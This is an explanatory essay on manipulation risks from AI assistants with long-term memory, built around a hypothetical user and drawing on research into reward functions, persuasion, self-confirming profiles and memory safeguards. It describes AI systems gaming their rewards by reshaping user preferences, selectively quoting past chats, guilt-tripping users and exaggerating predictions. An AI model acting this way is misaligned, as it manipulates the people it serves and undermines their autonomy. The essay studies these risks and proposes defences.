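Rewarding the model only when users are truly satisfied may not prevent manipulation, because an assistant that talks to someone for months can change what satisfies them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. Standard training assumes a fixed reward function that scores every action. In the paper's model, the score also depends on the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the AI's actions can change.

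They give the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he scores that action at −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further dose at +100. Suppose each step is scored by Bob as he is at that moment:

total reward = *R*θ₀ + *R*θ₁ + *R*θ₂ + …

The AI earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 over ten steps by converting Bob. He ends up satisfied, and the result counts as a success in training.

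Something similar could happen to Maya, even though no conspiracy theories are involved. In March she wants to hand over a project. If the assistant keeps telling her how thoughtful her drafts are, she may come to see drafting as her way of coping and stop wanting the conversation with her manager. Her ratings of the assistant would go up. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for the general danger that a system's own objectives end up looking like the user's wishes.

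Judging everything by what Maya wanted in March doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. An assistant tied to Maya's old goal might likewise keep pushing her towards a meeting after she had sensibly decided to look for another job.

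Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either left an incentive for undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious to be useful. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) explains that the most careful option permits only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every version of the person. An assistant that followed this rule could hardly tell Maya anything, because some possible future version of her might resent it.

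This theoretical difficulty doesn't make honest help impossible. Carroll and colleagues point out that people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count. A friend who noticed that Maya had stopped mentioning the project would probably ask whether she had changed her mind. An assistant can ask the same question, and it can avoid treating a preference it helped create as independent proof that it did well.

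### Does knowing someone make persuasion work better?

Manipulation that relies on memory is a serious danger only if personal information makes a model more persuasive. The best-known experiments on this seem to have conflicting results.

Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT tailor messages to people's psychological profiles. According to the summary in *Tailored to you* (2026), people found these messages more persuasive than generic ones, and the messages also affected outcomes such as how much people were willing to pay or donate.

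Salvi and colleagues (2025) studied debates in which 900 people faced either another person or GPT-4. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had personal information about its opponent, and that its odds of persuasion were then 81.2% higher than those of a human who had none. The second figure largely restates the first, since odds of 64.4 to 35.6 are about 1.81 to 1. The comparison also changes both the debater and the information, so the whole difference can't be attributed to personal information.

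Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran much larger experiments on political persuasion, with almost 77,000 people. They personalised arguments using people's demographic data or initial attitudes. According to *Tailored to you*, personalisation had a small effect compared with changing the model's size, its training or the rhetorical strategy in its instructions.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a gain can be real and still be small next to the effect of better training. The tasks also differed. Someone may have no firm view on a product but years of loyalty behind a view on tax, so a tailored sentence is more likely to change their view on the product. The results also depend on what is measured. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without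 consistently changing their donations.

The kind of data is another possible explanation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites the view that personality traits and moral values are more useful for persuasion than demographic facts. Knowing that Maya is a 38-year-old accountant suggests few arguments that would work on her but not on other accountants. This can't be the full explanation, though, because GPT-4 did well in the debates when it had demographic information.

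None of the three studies gave a model months of someone's private conversations. Maya's history might show that she concedes after an appeal to fairness and resists when she hears statistics, which is more useful to a persuader than her age or a personality score. Researchers are already building memory systems for persuasive dialogue. *MERIT* (2026) describes one that records which strategies have worked on a particular persona, why they worked, and what concessions the persona tends to make. Its tests cover interactions that span several years.

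Predicting how someone will respond can be benign. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes much the same ability for health and care. If an older person misses a dose of medicine, an agent would consider whether they forgot, feel unwell or have decided to refuse it, and then choose support within limits set by consent, reversibility and user control. But a model that can predict which reminder will help can probably also predict which one will wear the person down. An assistant with a long memory could therefore have larger effects than the modest ones found in political experiments.

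### What the company remembers and the user forgets

Maya has forgotten most of what she wrote in March, but the assistant can retrieve it in a moment. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that this imbalance gives a company power even though both sides were present for every conversation. Between people, forgetting is roughly mutual, and as old embarrassments fade, it becomes easier to forgive someone or accept that they have changed.

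An assistant's power to influence comes partly from choosing what to bring up. Suppose Maya's chats include three occasions when she regretted staying silent and two when waiting turned out well. An assistant could push her to book the meeting by quoting the three regrets word for word and leaving out the two times waiting worked. Every quotation would be genuine, and she would have trouble spotting the omission. Dorri and Zwick think such reminders become manipulative when they exploit a vulnerability or systematically steer people towards the company's aims and against their own welfare.

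The company's account of what happened can also become the authoritative one. A summary that begins "You usually back down" may replace Maya's own vaguer recollection, especially if she can't search the chats herself. The more she relies on the assistant to remember her past, the harder it becomes to switch to a competitor. Meanwhile, the company accumulates a record of her fears and weak moments, whether or not anyone ever uses it.

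Dorri and Zwick offer a theory and testable predictions, but no measurements. They expect a moderate amount of memory to help people and a lot of it to make them feel watched, but nobody knows how much is too much. Their remedies include limiting how long companies keep memories, separating memories from different areas of life, and giving users equal access to the records. Equal access would help Maya most, because a link to all five occasions would let her see what a selective reminder had left out. She has a legal right to a copy of her data, but getting one takes too long to help in the middle of a conversation.

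### Manipulative design in current chatbots

In May 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit that works on civil liberties, published *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), which lists 37 manipulative or deceptive designs that could apply to chatbots. Joshi and colleagues took most of them from earlier research on websites, games and robots, then looked for examples in current products.

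Several manipulative tactics depend on memory. A chatbot could reuse persuasive techniques that had worked on a user before, or present an offer when that user was distressed. It could also threaten to erase stored memories unless the user paid for an upgrade. Joshi and colleagues had no evidence that companies were timing offers to moments of distress, and they hadn't seen chatbots make payment threats. But they cite a study of companion apps in which the chatbot responded to 37% of attempted goodbyes by trying to make the user feel guilty or hinting at what they would miss. Such tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

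Some of the examples are less convincing. Joshi and colleagues count it as a manipulative pattern when ChatGPT answers a question about lab results and then offers to interpret the user's own report. Many people would welcome that offer, and ChatGPT told the user to leave out their name and ID number. The catalogue is more useful as a list of patterns to check for than as evidence of how common they are. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found little evidence so far that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, although chatbot use is correlated with such harm.

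Joshi and colleagues recommend that chatbots show people summaries of their usage patterns, to give them more control. Telling users about their own habits can therefore help protect them from manipulation, even though it can also be used to manipulate them.

### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation,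 again where significant harm is likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The phrase "aim or effect" matters for models that learn manipulation from feedback, because a regulator may not have to prove that anyone wanted to distort users' behaviour. Companies could still argue that the word "purposefully" requires proof of intent.

The late-night remark would almost certainly be legal under this article. An awkward meeting isn't significant harm, and tiredness isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities. The £60 course probably doesn't breach the article either, though consumer law has separate rules on hidden advertising. The case for a breach would be much stronger if an assistant inferred that Maya was short of money and used this to sell her a loan she couldn't repay. The law covers serious cases and leaves most everyday manipulation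 to the companies' own standards.

### Four questions to ask about a remark

Designers can do better than the legal minimum by asking four questions about any remark on a user's behaviour.

1. **Would it still work if the assistant disclosed its purpose?** "I waited until eleven because you say yes more often at night" would ruin the late-night remark. "You asked me to mention recurring problems" takes nothing away from the open one.
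2. **Does it serve a goal that the person holds?** The best evidence is something Maya has said she wants, preferably before the assistant began to influence her on the subject. If the goal is old, the assistant should ask whether she still has it.
3. **Can she refuse at no cost?** Costs include a colder tone, a repeated request and the loss of stored memories, as well as money.
4. **Who gains?** The company may gain from a helpful remark, since satisfied users keep paying. The answer becomes troubling if the assistant would have stayed silent, or recommended something else, without the commission.

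A remark should pass all four questions, because each one misses some problems. Nagging can pass the question about disclosure but fail the one about how hard it is to refuse. A sales pitch that discloses its commission at the top might pass the first and third questions without serving any of Maya's goals. A remark that earns the company nothing can still be manipulative if the model has learned that making users feel guilty changes their behaviour.

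The model shouldn't be the only judge of its own remarks. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason privately before replying, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Developers should therefore apply the same four questions to the rewards they train on, and have outsiders test the finished assistant with users who differ in how easily they are swayed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether those techniques change what people believe or do. Both measures matter, because an assistant that tries to make Maya feel guilty is at fault even if she ignores the attempt.

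## Keeping the stored description from confirming itself

After each conversation with Maya, the assistant saves something to memory that affects the next one. Suppose a background process condenses her ten requests into the entry "avoids conflict". Three months later, that entry may look much better supported. The software may have counted the same requests again, the assistant may have asked mainly about occasions that fit, or Maya may have heard the description so often that she has started to behave that way. Any of these can produce a self-confirming user model, a description that gains support because the assistant acts on it or counts the same evidence again. Careful storage can largely prevent the recounting, but it does much less to address changes in Maya's behaviour.

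### Counting the same evidence again

Suppose the assistant puts the chance that Maya avoids conflict at one in five, or odds of 1 to 4. She then asks for a softer version of a message, a request twice as likely from someone who avoids conflict as from someone who doesn't. This doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or a chance of one in three.

The software then describes that afternoon in a daily note, a weekly summary, a topic file, a monthly recap and her profile. If the model treats all five as new evidence, the odds double five times:

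1/4 × 2⁵ = 8

Odds of 8 to 1 equal a probability of 89%. All five summaries could be accurate, so checking them one at a time wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Only some current models make this mistake. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, asked models to estimate the probability of a hidden yes-or-no fact from six reports, three from each of two sources. The prompt explained how reliable the reports were and how much those from one source depended on each other, which was enough to calculate the correct answer. When a source's three reports were bound to be identical, they were worth one report together, but Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.9. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave partly overlapping reports almost exactly the right weight.

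The obvious remedy, telling the model to count each source once, made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies but less accurate when they were independent. Opus followed the instruction almost perfectly, and its typical error with independent reports rose from nearly zero to about 21 percentage points.

Maya's ten requests are only partly independent evidence. She made them on different days, but they all concern one manager and perhaps one bad project. In Shao and colleagues' test, three agreeing reports from one source counted as much as 1.7 independent reports when the correlation between them was 0.3, and 1.3 when it was 0.6. By the same logic, Maya's ten requests should count as more than one independent report but fewer than ten. A summary of a request should not count as additional evidence.

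Telling a model where its information came from doesn't always help. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether models accepted false claims about invented people. Two smaller models accepted far more of the claims when the number of reports rose from one to three, and a note that the reports all came from one source did not change this. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar problem in medicine, where a model may recognise that two publications describe the same trial but still give them too much weight as evidence.

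Training can close much of this gap. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, gave two small models chains of reports in which each new report repeated an old observation. After eight repetitions, models with ordinary training had shifted their estimates, on average, by the equivalent of moving from 50% to about 74%. Models trained to follow the chain back to its source shifted by the equivalent of moving from 50% to only 52% or 53%, and they still responded to new observations. But the prompts stated which report came from which, and an assistant can use that information only if its memory has kept it.

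Summaries can also remove doubt. Maya might write, "Maybe I'm avoiding this a bit," and the software might store "Avoids difficult conversations." Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested this with a software agent that decided who could access a company's files. In an early conversation, someone mentioned that Alice had become an administrator. She later lost that role, but the memory system never received that update. Two memory products stored the promotion as a plain fact with no sign of its age, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of the requests made in her name with one product and 75% with the other. When the conversation included the correction, both products updated the entry and the agent made no such errors.

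The agent's decisions depended more on how confident a memory sounded than on its source. Most of the five models acted on "Alice's clearance is admin" equally often whether or not the memory attributed the claim to a user. Changing the statement to "Alice is probably an admin" reduced wrongful approvals from 81% to zero in the two Claude models, and to between 24% and 40% in the other three. File access is very different from Maya's personality, and these models are now old, but keeping her "maybe" in the stored description would be an easy precaution.

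### Looking for what the profile predicts

Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, gave 58 female students a description of a typical extravert or a typical introvert. Each student chose 12 questions from a list of 26 to find out whether a stranger matched the description. The list included questions one would ask a known extravert, such as "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?", and questions one would ask a known introvert, such as what they disliked about loud parties. Students chose more of the questions that suited the type they were testing for.

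In a second study, 40 students asked 40 others the questions they had chosen. Twelve judges, who didn't know what the interviewers were testing, then listened to recordings of only the answers. They rated the people tested for extraversion as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic. Questions about extraversion can have this effect because almost anybody can describe livening up a party when asked.

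The slant in the questions was hard to remove. Students chose much the same questions whether they heard that 7 or 23 of the 30 women in the stranger's sorority were extraverts. A $25 prize for the most informative set of questions made no difference either. Only two of the 30 competitors chose equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions, and one of them won the prize by coin toss.

The list of questions may have caused much of this slant. In *Confirmation Bias and the Testing of Hypotheses about Other People*, Burchell (1986) found that the slant disappeared when people wrote their own questions. Interviewers also adjusted their questions as a conversation went on, and their final judgements showed little sign of favouring the idea they were testing. But Burchell found strong evidence of bias when people tested an idea about an acquaintance by searching their own memories.

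If the same is true of language models, the greater risk is in what an assistant retrieves about Maya, since it writes its own questions but relies on stored records. Nobody has run that comparison with an assistant. The entry "avoids conflict" could plausibly affect both, as in these invented examples:

| Without the entry | With "avoids conflict" in the profile |
|---|---|
| Asks, "What happened after last week's message?" | Asks, "What stopped you from sending last week's message?" |
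| Asks, "What would you like your manager to do?" | Asks, "What worries you about telling her?" |
| Searches old chats for "manager" | Searches old chats for "nervous about manager" |

Maya could answer every question on the right truthfully and still add support to the entry. She is probably somewhat worried about telling her manager, as most people would be. The search on the right would find her three nervous evenings and miss the Tuesday when she complained to her manager and got an apology.

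The assistant's questions may also become evidence for the stored description. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argue that people who overhear a leading question assume the questioner had some reason to ask it. A background process that summarises Maya's chats might similarly take "What stopped you?" as a sign that something stopped her.

A fair question can also mislead the assistant if it misjudges how strong the answer is as evidence. *Information selection and use in hypothesis testing* reports that people often choose informative questions but don't notice that one answer can be much stronger evidence than another. Suppose Maya's assistant asks whether she has ever put off a difficult conversation, and 99% of people who avoid conflict would say yes, as would 90% of everyone else. A yes multiplies the odds that she avoids conflict by only 1.1,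 while a no divides them by ten. An assistant that treated the two answers as equally strong would take nearly everyone's answer as solid support for its entry.

The assistant's actions can also hide evidence against its stored description. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gets no reply from an online service a few times and stores the conclusion that the service has failed. It then stops using the service, so it never discovers that the service was only busy. Similarly, an assistant that expects Maya to avoid conflict may write softer drafts. If she sends them, her messages look timid, and the assistant learns nothing about how she would have handled a blunt draft.

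Personal traits stored in memory affect what models do, even when the traits are irrelevant to the task. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored traits such as impatience or care with money, then gave agents tasks unrelated to those traits. Across the eight models tested, agents chose worse settings in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. The researchers designed the cases to provoke the effect, so it is probably rarer in ordinary use.

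### When the person changes to fit

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effects" for what happens when people react to being classified. A person who learns that they belong to a category may act differently, and experts may then have to revise the category to fit how its members now behave.

Psychologists and sociologists have described several ways this could happen. According to labelling theory, a label changes how others treat a person and which opportunities that person gets. If the assistant stops suggesting meetings because Maya "avoids conflict", she gets less practice at them. The questions she answers could also change how she sees herself. In 1981 experiments, people who answered questions mainly about their introverted moments came to see themselves as more introverted and acted that way, and questions about extraverted moments had the opposite effect.

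William Swann's self-verification theory holds that people seek confirmation of what they already believe about themselves, even when it is unflattering. Once Maya thinks of herself as someone who avoids conflict, she may prefer an assistant that agrees. The same preference would lead her to reject that description if she thinks of herself as blunt, so she needs a chance to object before the assistant relies on it.

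Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a mathematical account of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. In their opening example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default, so it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies the case closest to Maya's, where a prediction directly affects the person it is about.

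A small model shows how this could work. Let *b* be the share of difficult conversations that the assistant says it expects Maya to avoid. Suppose the share she really avoids is

rate = 0.3 + 0.5*b*

If the assistant said nothing, *b* would be 0 and she would avoid 30% of them. Suppose it begins with that correct figure and tells her. Her rate rises to 0.45. The assistant observes this and updates its belief, which raises her rate to 0.525, then to about 0.56, and so on. The process stops when the belief equals the rate it produces:

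*b* = 0.3 + 0.5*b*, so *b* = 0.3 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

An assistant that began with a belief of 0.9 would also end up at 0.6. From then on, it would expect Maya to avoid 60% of difficult conversations, and she would. Comparing its predictions with her behaviour would reveal no error, even though half of her avoidance would happen only because of what the assistant said.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, meaning the prediction is the best one for the behaviour it causes. In their example, a coin's bias depends partly on the forecast, and the solution has the same form, μ / (1 − ε), where ε is the strength of the forecast's influence.

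They also show that the stable prediction doesn't always have the smallest error. Suppose a company scores each prediction about Maya by the squared difference between *b* and what she does, counting 1 if she avoids the conversation and 0 if she doesn't. The average error is 0.3 − 0.1*b*, so it falls as *b* rises. The company gets the best score by telling Maya that she will always avoid conflict (*b* = 1), after which she does so 80% of the time. Training a model purely to predict its users could therefore reward it for exaggerating, because people are easier to predict when they act as described.

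The model makes the strong assumptions that Maya believes the assistant and always responds in a fixed proportion to what it says, that the assistant observes her true rate, which it can't do from her chats, and that nothing else in her life changes. The belief settles only because each change in *b* produces a smaller change in her behaviour. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated updating settles under certain conditions, including that people don't react too strongly to the prediction, and that it may never settle otherwise. The 0.5 is also invented. Nobody has measured this number for an AI assistant, and the real value could be close to zero for most people.

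Some evidence of similar effects comes from schools. Burchell describes an experiment in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils, whom they had picked at random, were about to make rapid progress. Those pupils gained more on intelligence tests than their classmates did. Critics have disputed the result, and later research generally found that teachers' expectations have small effects. An assistant's expectations could affect Maya less than a teacher's would, because the assistant doesn't grade her, or more, because she talks to it every day.

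### When naming a habit frees someone

A label can also help people change. An adult who learns that they have dyslexia may stop thinking of themselves as stupid and start asking for the right help. Maya might hear that she has put off the same conversation for eight weeks, dislike how that sounds, and have the conversation the next morning.

The same model covers this case if the influence is negative:

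rate = 0.3 − 0.5*b*

The belief now settles at 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2, so Maya avoids fewer conversations than she would have if the assistant had said nothing. A stronger warning could reduce her avoidance further at first. If the assistant told her it expected her to avoid half of these conversations, her rate would fall to 5%, and the prediction would look badly wrong even though it had helped her.

The sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", called a prediction that defeats itself a "suicidal prophecy". Burchell gives an example from 1980, in which researchers told instructors to spend more time on supposedly less able pupils, and those pupils then outperformed the supposedly abler ones. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that the purpose of a prediction is sometimes to prevent the outcome, as when a doctor estimates a patient's risk of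 an illness in time to treat it.

Accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a description was good for Maya, because a harmful description may come true and a helpful one may not. Whether a description reinforces her behaviour or helps her change it probably depends on whether she wants to change and whether it leaves her something to do. "You've put off this conversation three times" leaves her the option of having the conversation, but "You avoid conflict" may convince her that there is no point in trying.

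### Who decides what the pattern means

In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* (2026), Blashki, a doctor at the University of Melbourne, argues that people should work out the meaning of their experiences themselves. ChatGPT had given Blashki a summary of 909 conversations from the past year, including three themes. The summary was accurate, but Blashki was troubled by having accepted it without question, as if it were a considered judgement, and without doing any of the thinking that usually leads to self-knowledge.

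The argument is partly that Maya has evidence the assistant lacks, such as what she said to her manager in the corridor. But Blashki also thinks that interpreting one's own experience matters in itself, because people form an identity by making sense of what happens to them. Someone who leaves this to software could become easier to steer. On this view, even a correct interpretation can deprive Maya of something if she gets it before she has thought about the question.

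One reply is that nobody develops self-knowledge alone. Friends, parents and therapists offer interpretations, and people often need them because their own account is wrong. Maya may have told herself for years that her manager is impossible, when a colleague could see that she had never asked for anything. An assistant also can't avoid interpretation completely, since choosing which ten chats to show her suggests that they belong together. Blashki doesn't want assistants to stay silent, and is excited that they might detect burnout early.

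These two positions are easier to reconcile in memory than in conversation. If Maya asks what the assistant makes of her ten requests, it can answer without saving its answer as a fact about her. If she says, "I think I draft things to calm down," the assistant can record that as her explanation on that date, in her words. Its own theory can stay in the old chat, where she can find it, without affecting every later reply. Her explanation shouldn't become permanent either, because she may think differently later.

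### Safeguards and their costs

Maya's profile could contain an entry like this in place of "avoids conflict":

> "12 March: Maya asked for a softer version of a message about her workload. She said, 'Maybe I'm overreacting.' The assistant suggested the apology in the first line. On 20 March she said she had sent the message and got no reply. Source: two linked chats. Review in June."

The entry records an episode rather than a trait. It includes her doubt and the assistant's part in the draft, so that nobody later treats the apology as proof that she is timid. It also records what happened next, which counts against the idea that she avoids conflict.

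Fairly good evidence supports keeping episodes, though it comes from puzzles rather than user profiles. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve without memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions and updated them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it could solve only about half of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19 after 50 rounds.

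In another experiment, the researchers changed what the model could do when it updated its memory:

| How the model updated its memory | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrote its earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added new lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, but never rewrote any | 64.0% |
| Only added new lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the original episodes and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

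Hiding the old lessons raised the score by 20 points, presumably because earlier mistakes no longer influenced new lessons. For Maya, this suggests the software should write any new description from her chats without first reading the old one.

Episodes take more space than a two-word trait and give the model more to read. They also contain more that Maya might not want kept, so keeping them conflicts with privacy rules that favour storing less. The original records are not always accurate either. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can retrieve a mistake from a stored record, repeat it, and save the result as another record. Zhang and colleagues accept that some summarising is unavoidable because histories keep growing, but they recommend doing it selectively and keeping the original episodes.

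**Provenance**, a record of which conversation, date and words a claim came from, is the main defence against counting the same evidence more than once. With it, ordinary software can detect that five summaries describe one afternoon, so the model doesn't have to. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) has forecasting agents keep a similar list, which dates each fact and notes when several reports share one origin. The drawback is that when Maya deletes a chat, the software must either delete every claim that relied on it or keep claims that nobody can check. Deleting them is better, although she may lose a few entries she liked.

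Labelling a claim as unverified takes less work than tracing it but is less reliable. In Kwon's file-access test, such a label reduced wrong decisions from 77% to 18% in one Claude model and had no effect in two others. Telling the models to distrust the memory stopped the errors, but the models then refused to decide even when the memory was correct. The three models tested with a second source, an up-to-date staff directory, made every decision correctly. Maya herself is the best second source for most facts about her.

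**Expiry dates** limit how long the assistant relies on descriptions that were once true. The limit should run from the date of the event, because otherwise each new summary makes an old event look recent. A short limit would erase real patterns that recur slowly, such as a dispute at each annual review, while a long one might leave last year's manager in a user's profile. When an entry expires, the assistant can stop using it and ask about it if the subject comes up, though this gives the user one more question to answer.

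**Recording disagreement and counter-examples** keeps other explanations available. In Liao and colleagues' system, memory stores rival conclusions, each with its own probability. It had the best average results on two tests, one of long conversations and one of household tasks in a simulated environment. When new evidence supports a conclusion, the system updates its probability *p* as follows, where Δ is the strength of the evidence:

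new *p* = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ)

Raising confidence with each piece of evidence is reasonable if each piece is new. If the software feeds in five summaries of the same afternoon, each with a strength of 0.2, a conclusion that starts at 20% rises to 74%. Storing rival conclusions therefore works properly only if the software reliably records where each piece of evidence came from.

For Maya, the simplest version is to store "She says she sent three of these" beside the ten requests and always retrieve the two together. This makes the entries longer, and they may still include too few successes, because people seldom open a chat to report that a conversation went well. One sent message also doesn't disprove a pattern of nine unsent ones, so the assistant should show both counts.

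**User editing** lets the best-informed person fix mistakes. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) recommends that assistants ask users to confirm or correct persistent assumptions, and give them clear ways to review their memory and challenge inferences. But many people will never open the memory page. Those who do may delete accurate but unwelcome entries, or approve a vague description because people accept those too easily. Reading "avoids conflict" in an official-looking profile could also lead Maya to start believing it. A list of dated episodes is less risky for her to read and easier to correct, which is useful because her legal right to correction is little help against a judgement about her character.

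**Periodic rebuilding** means discarding the current description and writing a new one from the original evidence. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests using an unchangeable record of raw observations as the reference point, since repeated summaries can turn a mild preference into a strong one. A company would have to pay for a model to reread months of chats. It would also have to protect Maya's corrections, or the rebuild could bring back a claim she had rejected. The puzzle experiments support rebuilding in one pass, but nobody seems to have tested it on descriptions of real people.

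Rebuilding the description from the original chats can't remove the assistant's influence on those chats. If the assistant spent three months asking what she was afraid of and softening her drafts, the chats will show a worried woman who writes soft messages. The note about who suggested the apology helps a little. It would help more if the assistant had never called her someone who avoids conflict, and had occasionally offered her a blunt draft to see how she responded.

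## Measuring the effects on people over time

An assistant could follow every safeguard described so far and still not help Maya. To find out whether hearing about her ten requests helps her, researchers need to compare people who hear such remarks with similar people who don't, over weeks or months. None of the trials reviewed here made this comparison. The closest trials tested assistants that remember people, advise them or help them reflect. In these trials, memory had mostly small effects, and people readily followed advice, but the advice did little for their wellbeing. A trial of these remarks wouldn't be hard to design, though it may need several thousand people.

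### What memory changed in two trials

Google DeepMind's trial in *Tailored to you* comes close to Maya's situation. People talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, and on the last day they planned a difficult conversation they needed to have. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions of the model. One kept nothing from day to day, one received a running summary of earlier conversations, and one received a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in beforehand. The analysis covered 992 people who completed all five sessions.

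Most changes over the five days happened in all three groups. With each session, people felt closer to the model (*d* = 0.19) and found it more competent (0.15) and more useful (0.12). Memory made no detectable difference to any of these trends. The researchers attribute the changes to repeated exposure, which is plausible, but every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show what five days of thinking about relationships and filling in surveys would have done without one. The values of *d* are larger than a conventional calculation would give, because the researchers divided by the variation left after allowing for stable differences between people.

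After the first session, the memory group was less inclined to take the model's advice than the group without personalisation (*d* = −0.35), and so was the questionnaire group (−0.41). The memory group's model had no memories yet on the first day, only instructions to personalise, so those instructions are a more likely explanation for that group's result than resentment of a model that has information about them.

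People in the memory group may also have revealed more than they realised. The number of personal details in messages rose in every group and rose faster with memory, although the difference in the overall averages was not quite statistically significant. Yet people in the memory group didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. Memory had no detectable effect on regret or on how creepy people found the model.

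After the five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation were less comfortable than before about asking other people for advice. The questionnaire group didn't show the same drop. By the end, its members were more comfortable than the group without personalisation about asking experts (*d* = 0.29), and perhaps friends (*d* = 0.25, just short of significance). Maya might benefit more from talking to a colleague than to any assistant, so a trial of pattern confrontation should check whether being confronted makes her less likely to have that conversation.

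The trial didn't test the effect of pointing out users' repeated behaviour, because the researchers told the personalised models to be subtle. If a user liked quiet places, the model could recommend the library as a quiet place to study, but it wasn't supposed to explain why it suggested the library or reveal that it had a summary of past conversations. The memory group is therefore a good example of people using an assistant that draws on its memory without mentioning it.

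In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About half of them used a version that had summaries of their earlier chats. Participants rated how well the model remembered them at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without it.

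After a month, memory had no detectable effect on emotional health or on social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others. It moved people's view of the AI slightly from a tool towards a friend, by 2.98 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers also varied how warmly the model behaved, which moved the same rating by 14.48 points. An assistant's manner may therefore do far more than its memory to make it seem like a friend. That could matter for Maya, who might take "you avoid conflict" more seriously from an assistant she thinks of as a friend, though the trial didn't test this.

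### Following advice without feeling better

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested whether people act on an assistant's advice. They had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal problems said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Giving the model access to people's survey answers raised the rate for personal problems from 73.6% to 77.7%. Rates stayed above 60% even when the stakes were high.

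Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no detectable difference. Personalised advice led to slightly better wellbeing than unpersonalised advice, but no better than a chat about hobbies.

The researchers relied on people's own reports of what they had done, and some people may have claimed to follow the advice just to please the researchers. Even so, if the assistant told Maya, "Book a meeting this week," she quite possibly would, so the assistant needs to be right. Because the dip is temporary, asking her how she feels five minutes after an uncomfortable remark would be a poor way to judge the remark.

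The most encouraging trial tested Flourish, an app with an AI wellbeing coach. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American students to the app or a waiting list for six weeks. The coach chatted with students and suggested activities, and the app wrote a weekly report on trends in their mood, so students saw patterns from their own records. By week six, app users reported more positive emotion (*d* = 0.33). They also did better on loneliness, belonging and resilience, but negative emotion, depression, anxiety and stress showed no significant change.

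Two of the six authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. That doesn't make the results wrong, but the trial has other weaknesses. The waiting-list group received nothing, so some of the benefit could come from getting any new app that promises to help. The significant results on the main outcomes had *p*-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and effects like these often shrink when someone repeats the study. The trial also can't separate the effect of the weekly report from that of the rest of the app. When researchers asked students afterwards what using Flourish was like, only 1% credited the weekly insights with a benefit.

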